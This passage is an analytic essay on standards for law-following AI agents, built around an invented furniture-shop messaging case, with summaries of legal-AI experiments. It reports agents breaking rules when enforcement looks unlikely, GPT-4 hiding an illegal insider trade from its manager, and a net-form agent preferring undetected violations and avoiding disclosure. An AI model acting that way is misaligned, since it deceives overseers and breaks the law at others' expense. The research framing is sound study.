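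Diamantis's test is easier to apply to deliveries than to legal judgment, because injuries are easier to notice than legal mistakes. A developer could try something similar by giving agents and lawyers questions that courts have since decided and comparing how often each group was wrong. But people tend to litigate disputes that are expensive or bitter, so a good score on those questions wouldn't show how an agent handles a small deal like a $260 onion contract.

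## One unclear case decided under each standard

An invented example with round numbers makes the three standards easier to compare. A state law forbids businesses from sending consumers "commercial messages" without their consent, and lets consumers collect $500 per message. A furniture shop has an AI agent that looks for customers on an online marketplace, where people post requests like "wanted: small oak table." The agent could send 10,000 personalized replies that mention suitable items from the shop's stock. They would be worth about $40,000 to the shop, or $4 each. But it is unclear whether a reply to a public request counts as a commercial message. If it does, the shop could owe $5 million. In this simplified example, a single lawsuit would cover every message, no other law applies, and defending the lawsuit would cost nothing.

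American courts disagree on a real question much like this one. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets people on the national do-not-call list sue for $500 per violation over repeated unwanted "telephone calls", which the provision doesn't define. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a marketing text isn't a telephone call. Eichhorn and Desilme (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court Holds Texts Are Not "Telephone Calls" Under Section 227(c)(5)*, explain that the court took the phrase to have meant voice communication when Congress passed the law in 1991, and that nearby provisions use the broader term "telephone call or message". Trial courts mostly disagree. McGinley and Scher, in *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are 'Telephone Calls' Under TCPA*, report roughly 18 decisions since June 2025 that treat texts as calls and about 11 that don't. An agent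 that knew only this count might put the merits probability at 18/29, or about 62 percent.

### Three versions of the case

**Case 1: divided courts, few lawsuits.** The merits probability is 60 percent and the enforcement probability is 1 percent. Expected liability is 0.60 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $30,000. An agent following the net form of liability minimization sends the replies, because the $40,000 gain exceeds the expected liability. The expected profit is $10,000, with a 99.4 percent chance of gaining $40,000 and a 0.6 percent chance of losing almost $5 million. Many shop owners would turn down that gamble. An agent following the pure form sends nothing, because silence carries no liability.

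A best-reading agent also refuses, since the replies are probably unlawful. The 60 percent is the combined probability of every reading that forbids them. A good-faith standard that requires about 40 percent support, roughly what tax lawyers call substantial authority, might let the agent send the replies. The agent would have to sincerely believe that its position has that much support, and it might also have to disclose what it is doing.

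In **Case 2**, the legal position is strong but plaintiffs are eager to sue. The merits probability is 10 percent, but the enforcement probability is 50 percent because law firms sue over nearly any mass mailing. Expected liability is $250,000. Both kinds of liability minimizer refuse to send the mailing, while the best-reading agent and the good-faith agent send it. This situation is realistic. McGinley and Scher describe plaintiffs' firms choosing courts they expect to be friendly, so one court may dismiss a case over a texting campaign while another lets a case over the same campaign proceed to expensive evidence-gathering.

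**Case 3: settled law with almost no enforcement.** An appeals court has held that the law covers replies like these, so the merits probability is 98 percent. But consumers haven't heard of the ruling, and the enforcement probability is 0.1 percent. Expected liability is $4,900. The net-form agent sends the replies, and the others refuse. The $10 wage offer from Anthropic's shop was the same kind of case, with less money at stake.

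| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merits probability | 60% | 10% | 98% |
| Enforcement probability | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Expected liability | $30,000 | $250,000 | $4,900 |
| Liability minimization, pure form | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Liability minimization, net form | Sends | Refuses | Sends |
| Best-reading compliance | Refuses | Sends | Refuses |
| Good-faith standard, about 40% support | May send, perhaps only with disclosure | Sends | Refuses |

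The net-form agent and the best-reading agent disagree in all three cases. The net-form agent sends the messages whenever the merits probability times the enforcement probability is below 0.8 percent ($40,000 divided by $5 million), regardless of which probability is small. It therefore sends the messages that are almost certainly illegal and withholds the ones that are probably legal.

The pure form looks safest in the table only because it never lets the shop do anything. A developer could end up with it by accident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells people who deploy agents to engineer them "to minimize legal exposure". That is sensible advice to a company, but it would be a terrible instruction to give an agent literally.

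Some models already do something like the net-form calculation without being asked. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant meant to keep costs down. A state rule required vendors to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34 percent of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it always complied again. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time, with or without the $2,400 fine.

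Each condition had only 25 runs, and none of the twelve models is among the strongest of late 2026. Still, a fall from 100 to 34 percent is too large to be noise. The rule was also perfectly clear, so this is closest to Case 3. If a developer never picks a standard, the agent may still follow one, and which one seems to depend on the model.

### Changing one number at a time

The net-form agent's decision in Case 1 is sensitive to small changes in the enforcement probability. It sends at 1 percent but refuses above 1.33 percent, and probably no one can estimate the chance of a lawsuit that precisely. It is much less sensitive to the merits, since it would keep sending until the merits probability reached 80 percent. Changes in enforcement don't affect the good-faith agent, but if the merits probability rises from 60 to 61 percent, its legal position drops below the 40 percent bar. The best-reading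 agent is a bit less sensitive to the merits, because it refuses until the merits probability falls below 50 percent.

Now suppose the agent states in each reply that the message is an automated offer from a business and explains how to complain. If this raises the enforcement probability in Case 1 from 1 to 20 percent, expected liability rises to $600,000. A net-form agent will therefore not disclose if it has the choice. A good-faith standard might permit the messages only with disclosure, but the shop's owner would then probably cancel the campaign because the added liability would make it unprofitable.

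Lawmakers could fix this by reducing the damages for businesses that disclose. Disclosure makes a lawsuit 20 times as likely, so a business would save money by disclosing if its damages fell to less than a twentieth, or under $25 per message. That might be too little to compensate consumers or to interest a lawyer in suing, in which case lawsuits would become less likely again.

Raising the damages is only a limited remedy. The real telephone statute, as printed in the US Code (1999), lets a court award up to three times as much for a willful or knowing violation. If the invented law did the same, expected liability in Case 3 would rise to $14,700, and the net-form agent would still send the messages. Stopping it would take damages of about $4,100 per message, eight times the original amount. Tripling would stop the agent in Case 1, where expected liability would rise to $90,000, but a court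 might not call a violation willful when other courts were so divided. The higher penalty would therefore do the most to deter the messages that are least certain to be illegal.

If the shop is judgment-proof, with only $200,000 to lose, its expected liability in Case 2 falls to $10,000. A net-form agent would then send messages that it would withhold for a richer shop, while under the other two standards the agent's decision is the same for both shops.

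Suppose 1,000 shops each have 10,000 replies to send and use agents built on the same model. In Case 1, if the agents all follow the net form, consumers get ten million messages, and there is a 60 percent chance that all of them are illegal. If the agents all follow the best reading, nobody gets a message, and there is a 40 percent chance that the shops have together given up $40 million of lawful business.

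Mixing models from different developers would help somewhat. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often language models made the same mistakes on yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlation between errors was about 0.68 for two agents running the same model and 0.40 for agents running different ones. A standard formula treats n agents with error correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. With a thousand agents, these figures rise only to about 1.5 and 2.5. Legal questions may produce different correlations, but agreement among a thousand shops would be weak evidence that they had read the law correctly.

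Each net-form agent assumes a 1 percent chance of enforcement, which might be accurate for one shop acting alone. But ten million similar messages would attract attention, and if the chance rose to 1.4 percent, the campaign would have an expected loss for every shop.

### What the agent could do instead of refusing

The agent has options besides sending all the replies or none. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, counts refusal, warnings, clarifying questions, requests for confirmation and alternative proposals as possible safe responses. An agent should choose among these based on what it lacks.

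**Asking the shop's owner.** *DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes asking for permission from requesting a missing fact. That matters here because the owner can agree to risk the shop's money but can't consent to messages on behalf of consumers. A net-form agent should ask whether the owner will accept a small chance of a $5 million loss. A best-reading agent has no use for permission, but it might ask for facts, such as whether the marketplace's sign-up form already covers offers from sellers. A good-faith agent should tell the owner that the replies are probably unlawful but defensible, and wait for a decision.

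**Consulting a lawyer.** *Act or Escalate?* (2026) frames the decision to involve a human as a comparison between the cost of a mistake and the cost of the human's time. If a lawyer could say for certain whether the replies were lawful, the net-form agent in Case 1 would send them only if they were, because a known violation has an expected cost of $50,000. Its expected profit would rise from $10,000 to 0.40 × $40,000, or $16,000, so the opinion is worth up to $6,000. In Case 2, the opinion is worth up to $36,000. In Case 3, it is worth nothing, because even a certain violation has an expected cost of only $5,000 and the agent would send the replies regardless of the lawyer's answer.

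The best-reading agent would otherwise refuse in Case 1, so the opinion is worth the full $16,000 to its principal. In Case 3 the opinion is worth $800, which might be less than the lawyer's fee. In Case 2, sending without an opinion has an expected loss of $210,000, while sending only if the lawyer approves has an expected profit of $36,000, so the opinion is worth $246,000. But the best-reading agent has no reason to ask for one in that case, because it already thinks the replies are probably lawful and ignores the risk of a lawsuit. These figures are upper limits, because real lawyers can't offer certainty when courts disagree.

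**Seeking consent.** Lawyers give similar advice in the real dispute. McGinley and Scher advise companies to keep obtaining and documenting consent for marketing texts despite the Seventh Circuit's ruling. If a quarter of the consumers agreed and were as likely to buy as everyone else, the shop would make $10,000 with no legal risk, the same amount the net-form agent expects from sending all the replies in Case 1. If more than a quarter agreed, the net-form agent should prefer to ask. In Case 3, about 88 percent would have to agree, so it probably wouldn't ask. A best-reading agent would seek consent in both cases. A pure-form agent would be indifferent between getting consent and doing nothing, unless its developer added a rule to pick the more useful of two equally safe options.

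A message asking for consent might itself be a commercial message. US Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* (2020) defines a telephone solicitation partly by its purpose of encouraging a purchase, and "May we send you an offer?" arguably has that purpose. Putting the question in a public listing that interested people can answer would be safer.

Suppose the agent removes prices and links and only answers what people asked, such as how large a table seats six. If this really makes the replies less commercial and lowers the merits probability from 60 to 30 percent, every standard except the pure form would let the agent send them. Suppose instead that the agent keeps the wording but spreads the replies over several months and many accounts, which cuts the enforcement probability from 1 to 0.5 percent. Either change lowers expected liability to $15,000, so a net-form agent values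 the two equally. The other standards give the agent no credit for reducing the chance of enforcement.

**Sending only some of the replies.** The Seventh Circuit's decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, so an agent sending marketing texts could reach a different answer for a customer in Chicago than for one in Philadelphia. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could use location data and legal databases to work out which jurisdiction's rules apply. Even in those three states, the agent would have to check state telemarketing statutes and the federal restrictions on automatic dialing, which Eichhorn and Desilme warn still apply to texts there.

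### Where the standards agree

The standards disagree in these cases because the law is unclear or because enforcement doesn't match it. They mostly agree when the law is clear and well enforced. If the merits probability is 98 percent and the enforcement probability is 50 percent, the shop's expected liability is $2.45 million, and the agent should refuse under every standard. It should also refuse an order to charge 10,000 strangers' credit cards without permission, which is plainly illegal and which banks and cardholders would quickly notice. If a customer asks the shop what a table costs, the agent should answer under every standard, except perhaps the pure form taken literally, since silence would be very slightly safer.

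## Whether the chance of being caught should count

An agent that weighs gains against liability will break a law if the chance of enforcement is low enough. Under best-reading compliance and the good-faith standard, that chance doesn't matter, just as tax advisers aren't allowed to consider the odds of an audit. Ignoring the odds seems right for the $10 wage that Claudius offered, which was well below the legal minimum, but less obviously right for a delivery van going 68 miles per hour in a 65 zone.

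### Rules that nobody expects people to follow exactly

Suppose legislators set a highway speed limit of 65 because they expect the police to ignore anyone going less than 72, and they are happy with traffic at about that speed. A delivery company then replaces its drivers with software that never exceeds the limit. A 300-mile trip now takes 27 minutes longer than it did at 72, a delay the legislators didn't intend. If they had expected exact obedience, they might have set the limit at 72.

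An agent that considers the chance of being caught handles this case well without knowing what the legislators intended. The chance of a ticket at 68 is close to zero, so the agent keeps up with traffic. Legislators choose a rule, a penalty and an enforcement budget, and the burden on the public depends on all three. A $200 fine imposed for one violation in a thousand costs an average of 20 cents per violation. An agent that treats the rule as absolute makes the law much stricter than people are used to.

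Some real examples support the Cambridge workshop's worry about exact enforcement. Lawfare cites a speed camera in Zurich that issued millions in fines before the city scrapped it. It also cites research on the Google Fonts case. In 2022 a Munich court awarded a website visitor €100 because the site loaded its fonts from Google, which gave Google the visitor's internet address. People then used automated searches to find other sites that did the same and demanded money from their operators. The data protection rules were several years old by then, but most of those operators had probably never thought about how their sites loaded fonts.

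*The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) focuses more on how law changes. There is always a gap between what the law demands and what people do. Custers thinks that a very large gap makes people take the rules less seriously, but that closing it completely would also be a mistake, because occasional lawbreaking can reveal that a rule is no longer fair. He compares this to evolution, in which small deviations in DNA supply the variation that lets a species adapt.

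Custers is partly worried about technology that makes a violation impossible, as a speed bump does for speeding. A law-following agent is a bit like a speed bump for its user. The user can still do the job without the agent, but that becomes less practical as people delegate more work. Kolt adds that if AI systems also enforced the law perfectly, people who wanted to challenge a rule might face sanctions before a court could hear their case.

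One reply is that exact enforcement would get bad laws repealed. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* describes how public frustration could push policymakers to improve such laws. This could work for speed limits, which annoy nearly every voter. It is less likely to work for a rule that burdens a small or unpopular group. It may also fail when an agent picks a lawful alternative without telling its user that a rule blocked the first option.

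Custers has a point, but it supports open lawbreaking better than it supports weighing the chance of being caught. Amazon could sue Perplexity because it knew Perplexity's shopping assistant was visiting its site. An agent that weighs the chance of being caught prefers violations that nobody will notice, and courts can't rule on those. Quiet lawbreaking can still change the law if enough people do it, as happened with Prohibition, but that took years of lawbreaking so widespread that everybody could see it.

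### Where enforcement is weakest

Official tolerance is only one reason enforcement may be unlikely. The victims may not know what happened to them, the agency in charge may be short of staff, or, most worryingly, the lawbreaker may be powerful.

Lawfare points out that damages for official misconduct usually come from public funds, so senior officials have little financial reason to stop their subordinates from breaking the law. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found that police officers personally paid about 0.02 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases, and their employers paid nearly all the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that for many other wrongs by federal employees, a statute makes the United States the defendant instead of the employee. Victims often can't protect themselves on the spot either, because many states have abolished the right to resist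 an unlawful arrest.

Human officials may still fear prison, a ruined reputation or a congressional hearing, and many have a conscience. Replacing them with agents that minimize liability removes those restraints, even if no law changes.

A president can also pardon federal crimes. Suppose a president promises to pardon everyone involved in an illegal surveillance program. The promise doesn't make the program lawful, but it reduces the chance of a federal conviction to close to zero. An agent that takes the chance of enforcement into account would in effect treat the promise as permission.

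Private companies are easier to sue, but insurance can make lawsuits less of a deterrent. Even a net-form agent refused to send the furniture shop's messages when they were 98 percent likely to be illegal and 50 percent likely to draw a lawsuit. But if insurance covers everything above $10,000, the shop's own expected liability is 0.98 × 0.50 × $10,000, or $4,900, and the agent sends the messages because they would make $40,000.

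Insurers try to prevent this by refusing to cover deliberate lawbreaking and by charging risky customers more. But a shop whose agent relied on a debatable reading of the law may not look like a deliberate lawbreaker, and the insurer would have to know what the agent is doing to raise the shop's premium. According to Lawfare, liability can make insured companies safer only if insurers price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Cyber insurance doesn't seem to have improved security practices much. Some scholars are more hopeful about insurance for AI. Insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for it, though it is unclear whether they will collect enough data to reward careful customers.

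Directors' duties, as well as lawsuits, help keep companies within the law. As O'Keefe and colleagues note, a director who intentionally causes a corporation to break the law violates the duty of good faith. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, have held that this is so even if the director expects the violation to be profitable. Human employees and other agents also have no duty to obey unlawful instructions. A net-form AI agent would therefore be freer to break the law for profit than the directors of the company it worked for.

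### Separating tolerance from concealment

A compromise is possible because the enforcement probability has two parts:

enforcement probability = chance of detection × chance that someone who knows about the violation acts on it

Suppose a van going 68 passes a patrol car. The officer has a 90 percent chance of noticing its speed and, after noticing, a 1 percent chance of acting on it, so the enforcement probability is 0.9 percent. Now suppose a shop secretly underpays its workers. They have a 1 percent chance of finding out and, if they do, a 90 percent chance of filing a claim, so the enforcement probability is again 0.9 percent. If the gain and sanction are also the same, a net-form agent treats the two violations alike, even though the police usually tolerate the first and the workers usually don't know about the second.

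Under the compromise, the agent may consider what people would do if they knew all the facts, but never the chance that they won't find out. The van can go 68 because it would go the same speed with a patrol car right behind it. The shop has to pay its workers properly.

Official tolerance is usually weak evidence of what the law means, though. A speed limit of 65 is still 65 when the police don't enforce it. In 2013 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to leave most state-licensed marijuana businesses alone, and in 2018 it withdrew that guidance. Federal law prohibited the businesses the whole time. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge, so an agent that took the 2013 guidance as a change in the law could have exposed its principal to prosecution for conduct that officials had tolerated.

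Officials' behavior is better evidence when they explain it. If the agency that regulates futures had said publicly for sixty years that the onion ban doesn't apply to small private deals, that would lower the merits probability for Seymour Cash's contract. Even after Loper Bright, courts may give weight to an agency's interpretation if it dates from about the time of the statute and has stayed consistent. Silence is much weaker evidence, because the agency may never have heard of a deal like this one.

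So tolerance bears mainly on how strictly an agent should follow a rule, a question that O'Keefe and colleagues leave open. Tolerance should count only if it is public and applies to everyone, which rules out a promised pardon or a prosecutor who is lenient toward political allies. It also shouldn't count if it would deprive anyone of a legal right. A labor inspector's relaxed attitude wouldn't excuse the $10 wage, because the worker would still be entitled to the difference.

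The agent should also consider how many others are doing the same thing. A city may not mind if a few drivers stop in a loading zone for two minutes, but it may strongly object if 5,000 automated vans do it all day. The city got used to a certain number of violations by human drivers, which doesn't show that it would tolerate the vans.

This compromise keeps most of the appeal of counting the chance of being caught, since it lets the van keep up with traffic but doesn't count secrecy in a violation's favor. It makes more work for developers, who have to decide which rules qualify and update the list when officials change their minds. It also doesn't help much in government, where the people who know about a violation may be the ones who ordered it.

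### Fear and legitimacy in people

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known defender of the view that people obey the law mainly because they think it is legitimate. In 1984 he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by phone, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they did things like speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to get caught, and what they thought of the police and courts. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less, even after he adjusted for fear of punishment. Fear of punishment itself predicted relatively little. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Tyler as evidence that accepting the law is an important reason people follow it.

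But people may not report their own lawbreaking honestly, and a survey can't easily show what causes what. Later experiments on taxpayers point to a larger role for fear. In a 2011 study of Danish taxpayers, the economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that letters threatening an audit led people to report more income. People rarely evaded tax on income that employers and banks reported to the government, but evasion was much more common on income that taxpayers reported themselves. In an earlier experiment in Minnesota, letters that appealed to taxpayers' consciences had little or no effect.

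Penalties can also backfire. Okamoto and colleagues cite Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of Israeli day-care centers that began fining parents for picking up their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for extra child care. The fine was small, and a large one would probably have worked.

People seem to obey the law both because they think it is legitimate and because they fear punishment, in proportions that depend on the rule and on how easily they can hide a violation. Designers don't have to reproduce this mixture in an AI agent, so the evidence doesn't settle which motive to give it. The evidence is more relevant to how people may react to these agents. If people notice that companies' agents routinely break laws that nobody enforces, they may come to see the law as less legitimate and follow it less themselves.

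### Experiments that change the odds for AI agents

Research on this began with a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn. They had GPT-4, then one of the best models, play an investment manager at a simulated firm. GPT-4 was under pressure to perform when it received an inside tip. It made the illegal trade and then hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. According to Okamoto and colleagues, strong prohibitions in the instructions reduced the deception but did not eliminate it.

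*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that GPT-4 was continuing a story the researchers had set up, so the experiment doesn't show that the model came up with an intention to deceive. That is a fair criticism of some claims about AI deception, but it matters less here because an agent with access to a real brokerage account could do the same damage while playing a role.

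*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reuses the insider-trading scenario with seven open-weight models and varies the risk of detection. It tests single agents and teams of three, in which one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy and a third decides. Each figure for trading comes from 2,800 runs.

| | Low risk of detection | High risk of detection |
|---|---|---|
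| Single agents that made the illegal trade | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| Teams that made the illegal trade | 67.5% | 61.5% |
| Single agents that hid the reason, among those that traded | 88.2% | 89.3% |
| Teams that hid the reason, among those that traded | 88.0% | 90.7% |

A higher risk of detection cut illegal trading by half among single agents but had little effect on teams, perhaps because the deciding agent gave more weight to its teammates' recommendation than to the risk. Whatever the reason, results for single agents may not reliably predict how teams respond to the threat of enforcement, which matters because companies increasingly use teams.

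Training changed the teams' behavior more than the odds of being caught did. After Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, illegal trading across all conditions fell from 68 to 37 percent for teams and from 35 to 24 percent for single agents. The models were fairly small and already old in 2026, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to the best current ones.

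In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, the likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine rose together, so we can't tell which of them the models responded to. Another part of the experiment comes closer to changing the odds alone. When enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast followed the environmental rule 8 percent of the time, but 92 percent when it was told that another company had paid a fine. The same news raised Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 12 to 80 percent. The news might have made a fine seem more likely or suggested that other people take the rule seriously.

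Some models also reacted to weak enforcement much as the Israeli parents reacted to the fine. Kimi K2.5 complied 93 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned only that the state had a regulation, but 40 percent of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. If the model had assumed there was no penalty, learning of one should have made it more careful. Perhaps it had assumed a stricter penalty, or perhaps the figures led it to think of the rule as a cost.

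Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the instructions for models that react this way. This has no downside and is probably worth doing, but an agent with internet access can look up the fine and may also find out how rarely anyone pays it.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) is more optimistic about sanctions. It argues that capable agents will respond to legal penalties even if nobody trained them to, as long as they know about the penalty and it interferes with their goals. It also stresses that the penalty must hit the right target, because punishing one copy of an agent won't deter another copy that doesn't care what happens to the first.

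*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Anchor had instructions to create conflict, and it treated reports of its crimes as more conflict. Most of the other agents that received a sanction also broke the rules again. Catching Anchor more often would probably not have helped, because the sanctions didn't interfere with its goal and getting caught advanced it.

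Several models clearly took the chance of being caught into account, so we can't assume that agents will ignore it by default. The results also give little support for controlling agents mainly through enforcement, because teams barely responded to the risk of detection and Anchor didn't respond to sanctions at all.

### What would settle the question

A better experiment would keep the gain and the fine constant and separately vary how likely the action is to be unlawful and how likely enforcement is. For example, an agent could face one action that is 10 percent likely to be unlawful with a 90 percent chance of enforcement, and another with those numbers reversed, so that both have the same expected fine. An agent that takes both actions equally often is probably looking only at the expected fine, while one that follows the best reading takes the first and refuses the second. Another pair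 of cases could keep the overall odds the same but vary why enforcement is unlikely, with officials tolerating the conduct in one case and nobody finding out in the other.

Such an experiment needs about 1,600 runs per condition to reliably tell a 50 percent rate from a 55 percent rate. The models would also have to believe the odds were real, and they might not if they suspect a test.

This would show whether a particular agent counts the odds of being caught, but not whether it should. That depends largely on why enforcement is rare in the cases where the standards disagree. Researchers could collect a few hundred actions that a net-form agent takes and a best-reading agent refuses, describe them fully to the responsible officials and the people affected, and ask whether they would have taken legal action. If most would not have, the speed limit is a typical case, and agents should probably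 have more freedom to break minor rules. If most would have, the odds were low mainly because nobody knew about the actions, and there is little reason to let agents take advantage of that ignorance. The survey would work badly for agents that work for the government, because some of the officials answering it might have ordered the actions themselves.

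## Whether AI models can find the best reading without favoring their principal

All three standards rely on an estimate of the merits probability. The estimate can be inaccurate because the model doesn't know enough law, because its answer depends on the question's wording, or because it favors its principal. The last of these errors is probably the hardest to notice, since the principal will usually like the result.

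### Exams, interviews and lawsuits

Models have quickly become better at law. Lawfare's proceedings report that GPT-3.5 never got above a B when researchers gave it law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. On LegalBench, a leading collection of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. Newer models are probably even better.

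But exam questions include the relevant facts, which a principal often won't supply. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on this harder task, using 461 disputes that Chinese and American courts had already decided. A simulated client described each dispute as the client saw it, and the researchers kept the court's findings for scoring. On average, the client and the court saw about two-thirds of the facts differently. Each model had up to ten turns to question the client and then wrote a legal memo.

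GPT-5.5 did best. Its memos covered 84 percent of the facts that experts had listed, but handled only 58 percent of the facts and 54 percent of the legal issues correctly. It rarely made things up, scoring 0.93 out of 1 for sticking to what the interview supported. A bigger problem was that it asked only 58 percent of the questions that the experts thought a lawyer should ask. An agent could therefore get the law wrong before it starts interpreting it, just by accepting the principal's account of what happened.

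Scoring answers as right or wrong also isn't enough for an agent that needs probabilities. Its estimates should be calibrated, so that outcomes it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this for ordinary American lawsuits. The researchers collected 102,721 civil cases from 12 states and used a language model to extract information from each filing. They then trained a statistical model on the earlier cases and tested it on the later ones. The model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record at the time of each estimate.

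The model's top choice was right 61 percent of the time. Always guessing that the plaintiff would lose would have been right 44 percent of the time. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90 percent chance, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time.

Richer information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved the forecasts in predictable cases but added little in unpredictable ones, so this is more encouraging for easy cases than for gray areas. Injury cases and other torts were the easiest to predict. Business, intellectual property and property disputes were among the hardest, and a commercial agent will probably face many of them.

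Predicting how a lawsuit will end is also different from estimating the merits probability. About a third of the cases settled, which doesn't show who was right, and Lera and colleagues counted a dismissal on procedural grounds as a loss for the plaintiff. Their model also used the past win rates of the law firms on each side. A liability minimizer would use the fact that its principal can afford better lawyers, but a best-reading agent should ignore it, even though this makes its predictions of lawsuit outcomes a little worse.

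### The same question in different words

Some judges have already asked chatbots what words mean. In a case about whether a landscaper's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Not Ready for the Bench*) tested whether such answers are stable. It asked 15 models about 138 short insurance disputes, wording the question about each dispute in nine ways. One wording asked whether the policy covered the customer, "yes or no", and another changed this to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the customer was covered, or wasn't. Only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced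 the same answer to all nine wordings.

That result makes the models look a bit worse than they were, because some of the wordings would confuse people too and many of the models were small. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

But GPT-4 also disagreed with people fairly often. An earlier study had asked about 30 people to judge each dispute. Even with a cutoff tuned to fit their answers, GPT-4 matched the majority only 83 percent of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched it 61 percent. In one dispute, a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered the damage.

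Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions. As Purushothama and colleagues describe it, Choi found that the wording mattered considerably across various models and training methods. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that leading models could give different answers even when the wording stayed the same. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Stein and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments cited in support of using AI to interpret the law produce brittle and frequently arbitrary results. They also doubt that a stable answer would necessarily measure what a legal text means.

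*Prompting from the bench* tested models that were several generations old by late 2026. Most of the models chosen had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, and the researchers read each answer from the first word the model produced, so the models could not reason first. A current agent would normally reason before answering, which would very likely help, but the result is still a good reason to test a new model with several wordings before trusting its answer to one.

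If instability were the only problem, an agent could word the question several ways and take the majority answer. Suppose each wording produces a wrong answer 30 percent of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of nine will then be wrong only about 10 percent of the time. In practice the errors are correlated, so the improvement would be smaller. The agent also has to choose its wordings in advance and count every answer. Otherwise it can vary the question until it gets the answer the principal wants, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

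### Models as judges

When models decide whole cases, they often look more consistent than people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an invented appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions of the case made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision inconsistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, while the opposite was true for the judges. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like GPT-4o, and no prompt Posner and Saran tried made GPT-4o behave more like a judge.

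Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a dispute about which jurisdiction's law applied. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges decided the dispute inconsistently and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules the same way every time and made no mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences GPT, Gemini and Claude gave for two fictional crimes with those of 123 retired judges, and the models' sentences varied significantly less.

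These results don't establish that the models are better at law. *Judge AI* had only about eight judges for each version of the case. Both of Posner and Saran's experiments used problems with an answer that the formal rules favored, so they provide less evidence about gray areas, where the formal rules may not favor either side.

Whether an agent should ignore sympathy also depends on the standard. A best-reading agent probably should ignore it. A liability minimizer has to predict what the actual judge will do, and GPT-4o would have predicted those 31 judges poorly. The merits probability assumes a competent and honest court. The judges were presumably both, so even a best-reading agent has some reason to take their sympathies into account if it works by predicting courts.

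Posner doesn't think AI will replace judges any time soon, partly because models learn from the reasons judges state in their opinions, which may leave out what actually influenced them. Scholars at the Cambridge workshop raised the same problem about using opinions as data. Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. This doubt matters most for the good-faith standard, under which an agent must actually hold the legal position it acts on.

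Models can also agree with each other where lawyers don't. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. The examiners agreed with each other and with the models when the grading rules settled the matter. When the rules didn't address a point of interpretation, the examiners split two to one between reasonable readings, but 22 of the 26 models matched the majority's reading or came close to it. Someone who polled the models might think this reading was 85 percent likely to be right. Three examiners aren't many, but their disagreement is better evidence of whether the rule was clear than the models' agreement is.

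The way people ask the question may contribute to this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word, as Newsom did, assumes that there is one correct answer. If a park bans vehicles and an ambulance drives in, a model that must answer yes or no won't show how close the question was. An agent should instead ask which readings are plausible and how much support each has. This leaves room for doubt, though it doesn't guarantee good probabilities.

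### Making models agree on what a rule requires

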